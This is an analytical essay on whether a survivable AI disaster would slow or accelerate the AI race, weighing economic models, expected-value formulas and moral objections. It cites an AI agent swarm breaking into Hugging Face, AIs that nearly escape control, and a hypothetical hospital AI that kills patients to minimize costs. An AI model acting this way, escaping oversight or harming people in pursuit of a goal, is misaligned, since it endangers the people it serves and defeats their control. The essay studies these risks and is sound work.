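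The size of the winner's advantage also matters. Tan builds on economic research about firms racing to adopt a technology or win a patent. In that literature, *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that two firms can both adopt late rather than race if the gain from going first is small enough.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models a patent race in which the winner takes everything but nobody knows how long the research will take, so the firm that starts first may lose. Both firms sometimes wait longer than a single firm would, because starting would provoke the other into a race that neither wants yet. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints. In her model, greater uncertainty about the patent's value can make joint waiting possible.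 A disaster that left people unsure what AI was worth might have the same effect.

Tan assumes that a rival will race regardless, as a government would if it had already made up its mind. A public disaster is one of the few events that could make two governments reconsider at the same time, each knowing that the other has seen it too. But Abraham and colleagues stress that countries must be able to verify each other's restraint, since each will want to accelerate if it suspects that the other is doing so. Without such checks, both might race after a disaster out of mistrust, even though both would prefer to stop.

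Recent history doesn't settle which model is right. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they once did. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, a declaration by 28 countries later that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. Tan points out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were giving these warnings. Both accounts can be true, because people may become more worried about a danger and still not trust their rivals. Also, none of these events followed an AI disaster.

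### Fear and impatience

People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to invest in its future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, ask how this affects the willingness to prevent extinction. They separate each person's own risk of dying in a given period, m, from the risk of human extinction, M. If the birth rate is b, a family that cares equally about all its descendants values a benefit one period away at

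(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

times its present value. When births exactly replace deaths, this is simply 1 − M. Children can carry on after a parent dies, but nobody can carry on after extinction, so the fear of extinction always makes people less patient.

Suppose a disaster raises the perceived risk of extinction from 0.1% to 2% a year. The value of a benefit 20 years away would fall from 98% to 67% of what it would be worth today. A long program to train safety researchers would then look less worthwhile compared with the profits from using AI now. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger could be counterproductive, and Tan cites their result as a second reason why fear may not slow the race.

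The effect is probably modest, though. Growiec and Prettner model how people would discount the future, not how they would decide about prevention. They also make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the extinction risk, which a pause or safety research is meant to do. Even an annual extinction risk of 5% would reduce the value of a benefit by only about 7% over the 18 months of Gan's full-speed takeoff. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that people in experiments discount the future by about 33% a year, and adding two percentage points would hardly change that. The increase would matter more compared with the rate of about 5% that economists use for whole economies.

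*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. Impatience is therefore most likely to weaken slow projects and measures that people doubt will work. After a disaster, a government would have to persuade voters both that they were in danger and that its plan would make them safer.

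### A disaster as an advertisement

A disaster can also show how powerful AI has become. If an AI disabled a country's power grid, a general who had doubted this was possible would be convinced, and might want a similar AI. In Tan's model, this raises the prize, V. Developers deploy when πV exceeds I, so a disaster speeds up the race if the rise in V more than offsets any fall in π.

Suppose the prize is 1.2, just below the original threshold of 1.25. A disaster that lowers π from 0.8 to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 2. If the same disaster convinced developers that the prize was worth 2.4, they would deploy at once. For this fall in π, the break-even point is a 60% rise in the prize.

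Demonstrations of power also make agreements harder. At a prize of 2, each developer would wait only if it thought its rival had at least a 30% chance of waiting, or 15% once D had doubled. If the disaster also raises the prize to 3, the threshold becomes 35%, so the developers would need more trust to hold back than they did before the disaster, even though they would be more frightened.

The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own bomb program and tested a weapon four years later. But the bombings were deliberate and the weapons worked as intended, whereas an AI accident would also show that the system's makers had lost control. After such an accident, governments might want the capability without believing they could control it.

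Whether a disaster would speed up the race therefore depends largely on the kind of disaster. If an AI managing a power grid cut off hospitals, the failure would mostly show that AI is unreliable, and customers might stop buying it. An AI that designed a new germ or broke through a country's cyber defenses would look both dangerous and useful, and its victims might want AI to protect themselves, as happened on a small scale after the attack on Hugging Face.

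The desire for more AI could also take effect sooner than any new rules. Investors can move money within days of seeing what a system can do, while Congress usually takes far longer to pass a law. A disaster could therefore speed up the race at first, even if it eventually led to strict regulation.

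## How should a survivable disaster be valued?

A disaster that leads to strict regulation could kill as many people as one that speeds up the AI race. Suppose each kills 1 million people, and humanity would otherwise face a 40% chance of extinction. The regulation lowers that chance to 39%, while the faster race raises it to 41%. For the 8 billion people now alive, that two-point difference amounts to 160 million expected deaths. An analyst who counted only the direct damage would call the two disasters equally bad.

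### Putting later risk into the calculation

The four-state model can include both kinds of harm once each state has a value. Let V₀ be the value of the world before a warning, V₁ its value afterward and V_s the value of lasting safety. Extinction has a value of zero. Over a very short time dt,

V₀ = u·dt + (1 − ρ·dt) × [s₀dt × V_s + w·dt × (V₁ − L) + x₀dt × 0 + (1 − s₀dt − w·dt − x₀dt) × V₀].

Here u is the value of one year of everybody's life before a warning, and ρ is the rate at which the analyst discounts the future. The bracket covers everything that can happen next. Humanity may reach safety, at a rate of s₀, and gain V_s. A warning may come, at a rate of w, and leave a world worth V₁ minus the direct loss L, meaning the deaths, injuries and destroyed property. Extinction, at a rate of x₀, leaves nothing. Usually none of these happens and the world is still worth V₀, which is why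 V₀ appears on both sides and the equation is recursive. Solving it gives

V₀ = [u + s₀V_s + w(V₁ − L)]/(ρ + x₀ + s₀ + w).

The value after a warning has the same form, without a further warning:

V₁ = (u₁ + s₁V_s)/(ρ + x₁ + s₁).

The yearly value u₁ may be lower than u, for example because a pause in AI development delays new medicines. Such continuing losses belong only in u₁, because including them in L as well would count them twice.

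Without discounting, an endless safe future would be infinitely valuable. It is simpler to leave out u and give survival a single finite value, V. A world with an eventual extinction probability of q is then worth (1 − q)V. A warning changes the value from (1 − q₀)V to (1 − q₁)V − L, so its net value is

(q₀ − q₁)V − L.

Both probabilities have to describe the same world. In the earlier example where a disaster was also evidence that AI was dangerous, the response reduced the risk by 20.5 percentage points, although people's estimate of the risk fell by only 2.5 points.

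A warning is also worth less if another would probably have come anyway. Suppose a later warning would do the same damage and prompt the same response. If m is the chance that it would arrive in time, the gain from having the warning now is (1 − m) times the net value above. This factor can shrink a net gain or loss, but it can't turn one into the other.

Discounting shrinks the benefit, because the deaths happen now and the extinction they might prevent would happen later. If life is equally good in every state where people survive, the analyst can keep the same formula and replace each extinction probability, x/(x + s), with x/(ρ + x + s). In the original example, the response to a warning lowers the risk from 40% to 20%. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the corresponding figures are 20% and 10%, so the benefit is half as large. With discounting, delaying extinction also has some value.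 If people respond by halving both the extinction rate and the safety rate, the eventual risk stays at 40%, but the discounted figure falls from 20% to about 13%.

### Counting lives

The simplest choice for V is the 8 billion people now alive. Lowering the extinction risk from 40% to 39% then saves 80 million lives in expectation, and raising it to 41% loses 80 million. The table subtracts the direct deaths from these figures.

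| People killed in the disaster | Risk falls to 39% | Risk stays at 40% | Risk rises to 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about +80 million | −10,000 | about −80 million |
| 1 million | +79 million | −1 million | −81 million |
| 10 million | +70 million | −10 million | −90 million |
| 100 million | −20 million | −100 million | −180 million |

In the first three rows, whether the response lowers or raises extinction risk matters far more than the death toll. A disaster that killed 10 million people would save as many expected lives as it took if it lowered the extinction risk by an eighth of a percentage point. In the last row, a one-point reduction in risk is too small to make up for the deaths.

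These figures count all deaths equally, whenever they occur. If extinction came decades from now, many of today's 8 billion people would already have died of other causes, so the benefit would be smaller if measured in years of life.

Counting future generations has the opposite effect. If the population stayed at 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, 100 million people would be born each year. That adds 100 billion lives to V over a thousand years, and 100 trillion over a million years. With the longer future, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected trillion lives. The disaster that killed 10 million people would break even if it lowered that probability by one in 10 million.

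Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when people who would otherwise have been born never exist. Anyone who counts this loss fully must accept that the harm from bad responses to a disaster becomes as enormous as the benefit from good ones. The direct deaths then hardly affect the total, and whether it is positive or negative depends almost entirely on the sign of q₀ − q₁.

### A deadly disaster with a positive value

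The formula implies that a disaster could kill millions of people and still be better, in expectation, than no disaster. Some people who build AI apparently believe something similar. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in early 2026 that the head of an AI company had privately told him the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because it would get governments to regulate, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell explains that the executive was comparing this with a future in which governments never intervene. So the executive was claiming that q₀ is very high and that a disaster would lower it. That comparison leaves out the possibility of governments acting without a disaster.

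In a related argument, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) conclude in *AI Safety* that preventing small failures can be harmful even if nobody learns from them. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not stop her from eventually falling. Giving her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They argue that AI safety measures may work the same way. If some failure is bound to happen, and a more powerful AI does more harm when it fails, then measures that postpone the first failure make it worse.

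They present this argument as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise. One weakness is that the argument ranks actions by the first failure alone, which gives the wrong answer in a case they discuss. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but fewer people die in total.

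The example changes if losing the village might lead people to protect the town. By the formula above, letting the village burn would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of losing the town by more than 2,000/30,000, or about 6.7 percentage points.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that learning can rescue the case for safety measures. They reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. But this treats the climbs as independent, while people who expect learning believe that one fall changes the next climb. Their better reply is that learning depends on fallible people and institutions, which may not keep up with AI. They also argue that safety becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage takes no precision.

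If they are right that safety can never become good enough, the safety rate is zero unless people stop building more powerful systems. A warning would then lower the eventual risk only by persuading them to stop. Cappelen and colleagues admit that they cannot decisively rule out that a severe first failure would end all climbing while a mild one would not. In that case the smaller, earlier failure could be the worse one. If 10,000 deaths changed nothing and a million deaths lowered the extinction risk by a percentage point, the larger disaster would lead to about 79 million fewer expected deaths overall.

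### Nobody knows which way people would respond

The calculation so far assumes that someone knows what the response would be. Suppose instead that a disaster kills 10 million people and then either lowers the extinction risk by one point or raises it by one point. If V includes only people now alive, the disaster has a positive expected value when the chance of the good response is above 56%. If V includes a million years of future people, the threshold is 50.0005%. No study of floods, reactors or arms races is precise enough to distinguish 50.0005% from 49.9995%, so a person who counts the distant future cannot reliably say whether such a disaster would be good or bad. This is a reason to distrust any confident claim that the disaster would help, but it doesn't show that the expected value is negative.

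Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks the usual response to such a disaster would be confusion. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would minimize costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power outage and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some commentators are debating whether doctors should have kept those patients alive. The deaths would then not have reduced the risk. Elmore argues that people recognize a warning only if someone has already explained the danger, so campaigners need to do the same work whether or not a disaster is coming.

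*Will there be warning shots?* makes a similar point about technical knowledge. A united international effort with tight monitoring might learn a great deal from an AI that nearly escaped, but the supplement compares today's developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad and don't realize that mercury is the poison.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises the possibility that governments might respond to a cyberattack or an epidemic by spending money on making society more resilient. This would be a sensible response, because it would make the next disaster of the same kind less harmful, but it might not change the chance of losing control of AI.

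The damage can also weaken the people who have to respond. A severe pandemic might leave governments too busy to restrain AI, and a collapse of industry could be much worse. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* gives an early guess that a collapse to preindustrial technology would add 29 percentage points to the chance of extinction. For a population of 8 billion, that is 2.3 billion expected deaths, in addition to those from the collapse itself. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude in *Automation and Its Discontents* that a useful warning would have to be alarming enough to make people act together without doing irreparable damage, but nobody can ensure that a disaster falls within that range.

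All these objections lower the estimate of q₀ − q₁ without challenging the model itself, so a person who accepts them can still agree that a disaster would be worth having if that difference were large enough.

### Learning the same thing without the deaths

A disaster should be credited only with what people would not have learned by less harmful means. Suppose a disaster would kill 10 million people but lower extinction risk by a full percentage point, for a net gain of 70 million lives. If a demonstration had already achieved half of that reduction, the disaster's net gain would fall to 30 million. If safer methods had achieved more than seven-eighths of it, the disaster would be a net loss. When the response is uncertain, a smaller reduction from safer methods is enough to make the disaster a net loss. With a 60% chance of a response that lowers the risk by one point and a 40% chance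 of one that raises it by the same amount, the disaster's average net gain is only 6 million lives. If a demonstration had already achieved half of the expected reduction, the disaster would bring an average net loss of 2 million.

Several safer sources of evidence already exist. Testers can look for dangerous abilities before release, and companies can report near misses. Researchers can train an experimental copy of a model without one of its usual safety steps, to see how much of its good behavior depends on that step. A participant in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* hopes that a convincing enough demonstration could persuade politicians, military leaders or the public, perhaps with a different one for each group.

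Evidence of this kind changes some minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 forum post, describes how its writer had read about AI risk for years without quite believing in it, until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident in which nobody died. Elmore reports a similar reaction to first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, which was a product working as intended. These are individual reactions from people who were already interested, so they are weak evidence of how voters or heads of government would react.

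*Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write effective rules. Tests and incident reports could supply both. However, the same post notes that researchers who believe the danger is very great have a motive to exaggerate ambiguous results, and some critics say they have already done so. Staged demonstrations are easy to dismiss. Harmless incidents can also reassure people, as the hurricane experiments found, so these safer sources of evidence may prompt less government action than a disaster would.

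A commenter on Elmore's post argues that accidents are useful mainly to engineers. The political will to make aviation safe already exists, but investigators still need real crashes to learn exactly how aircraft fail, and the commenter expects AI to be similar. But investigators can also learn from failures that kill nobody, as they did from the records of the Hugging Face attack. The aviation comparison is therefore a much stronger argument for running AI systems in realistic conditions and recording what they do than for letting failures become deadly.

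Sterri and Skjelbred propose a different substitute, the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. They think mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss as a technical glitch, and that labor movements could demand a worldwide ban on advanced AI research. To provoke that anger, safety advocates might even have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge serious dangers, including that skilled people without work might turn to terrorism, voters might choose authoritarian governments, and instability could make war more likely.

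The plan also faces an objection from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argue that unrest over automation has usually delayed machines without banning them. The Luddites, for example, failed to keep machinery out of English textile mills. They find one lasting exception, a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers from pumping their own gas. Unrest in one country also need not affect policy in another, and the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI is to give up. Deliberately speeding up job losses would therefore hurt people for a doubtful benefit, and the same objection applies to hoping for an accident.

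### Using deaths as a means

Elmore's main objection is moral. She calls it callous to hope for a disaster and says she will never do so, because disasters are what she is trying to prevent. A commenter suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", meaning any moment when the public and politicians are unusually attentive. This is a different hope if the window could be an election or a striking test result, but not if the speaker still has thousands of deaths in mind.

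Judging that an event would be good overall does not give anyone permission to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a principle that separates the two, under which it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. A government that approves an AI system for hospitals may foresee that rare errors will kill some patients, but the benefits to other patients don't depend on those deaths. If a company released a system with a known flaw so that an accident would frighten politicians, it would be using harm as a means, because its plan would depend on the accident.

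The company might answer that only the publicity was useful and that it would have been delighted if everyone had survived. Warren Quinn's version of the principle leaves little room for this excuse. Quinn distinguishes direct from indirect harmful agency. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that direct agency "requires neither that harm itself be useful" nor an especially close causal link between the harm and what is useful. Agency is direct when the plan works by involving the victims. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reject the principle.

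Allowing an accident is harder to judge than causing one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne favor what they call accident leveraging, which means working hard after an accident to turn it into a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred object that this strategy would make serious accidents significantly more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They doubt this is permissible.

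Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they do not support causing accidents. They add that, in a loose sense, everybody allows accidents all the time, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. In the sense that matters morally, someone allows an accident when they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help. They argue that, by this standard, people who support leveraging do not thereby support allowing accidents, even if leveraging makes accidents more likely.

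Their answer works better for some people than for others. A campaigner who spends the year drafting legislation instead of testing models has not allowed the accidents that better testing might have caught. But an engineer who found a dangerous flaw in her own company's model and kept quiet, hoping for a useful scandal, would be allowing the accident in the sense that the three philosophers condemn, because preventing such harm is her job.

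One could try to account for this objection in the model by giving more weight to deaths that somebody deliberately allowed. If each one counted as 100, a disaster that killed 10 million people would count as 1 billion deaths, far more than the 80 million lives gained from a one-percentage-point fall in extinction risk. But if V includes a million years of future people, the same fall is worth a trillion lives, and the extra weight no longer matters. A larger L also can't represent the belief that using people's deaths as a means is wrong however much is at stake. That belief restricts what people may do, whatever the value of the outcome, so it conflicts with the model's ethics, not its estimates. Many people think this restriction gives way when the stakes are extreme, but they would still need to know whether the disaster would help, so all the doubts about q₁ apply here too.

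### Spending on smaller disasters

Suppose a safety program would cut the chance of an AI disaster that kills 10 million people from 10% to 5%, saving 500,000 lives in expectation. If the disaster would have lowered extinction risk by one percentage point, the program also gives up a 5% chance of saving an expected 80 million lives. That is an expected loss of 4 million lives, so the program's net effect is a loss of 3.5 million. If the disaster would have raised the risk by one point, the program saves 4.5 million. If the disaster is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by that amount, the two effects cancel and the program saves 500,000.

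A lost warning can outweigh the direct benefit of prevention, but only if the planner is fairly confident of a good response. The example also assumes that the program does nothing else, but Sterri and Skjelbred point out that preventing minor accidents can show researchers how to prevent catastrophic ones. If the program also directly lowered the extinction risk by just 0.05 percentage points, that would be worth another 4 million lives, and the program would be worth funding even if the disaster would have led to an excellent response. Better security for model weights might have both benefits, but a filter that stops one chatbot from giving bad medical advice probably would not.

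Reducing the damage can be better than preventing the event. The climber's friends could put a cushion under her, and she would still learn that she had fallen. An AI company could similarly confine its agents to systems where an escape would do little harm, record everything they do and publish the results. The flood insurance data suggest that a smaller disaster need not produce a much weaker response, although severe events seem to have more influence on government policy.

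In this example, preparing a good response is worth more than preventing the disaster. If the disaster has a 10% chance of happening, a plan that enabled the response to reduce extinction risk by one more percentage point would save 8 million lives in expectation, 16 times as many as the prevention program would save directly. Such a plan might include draft legislation, agreed triggers for a pause and investigators with access to the companies' records. It also wouldn't make any disaster more likely.

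Preparation and prevention support each other in practice. Sterri and Skjelbred observe that people who have done nothing to prevent an accident will find it hard to use it as an argument for safety. If journalists discovered that campaigners had opposed a cheap safeguard because they wanted a warning, the public would have good reason to ignore them, and the deaths would not lead to any improvement in safety.
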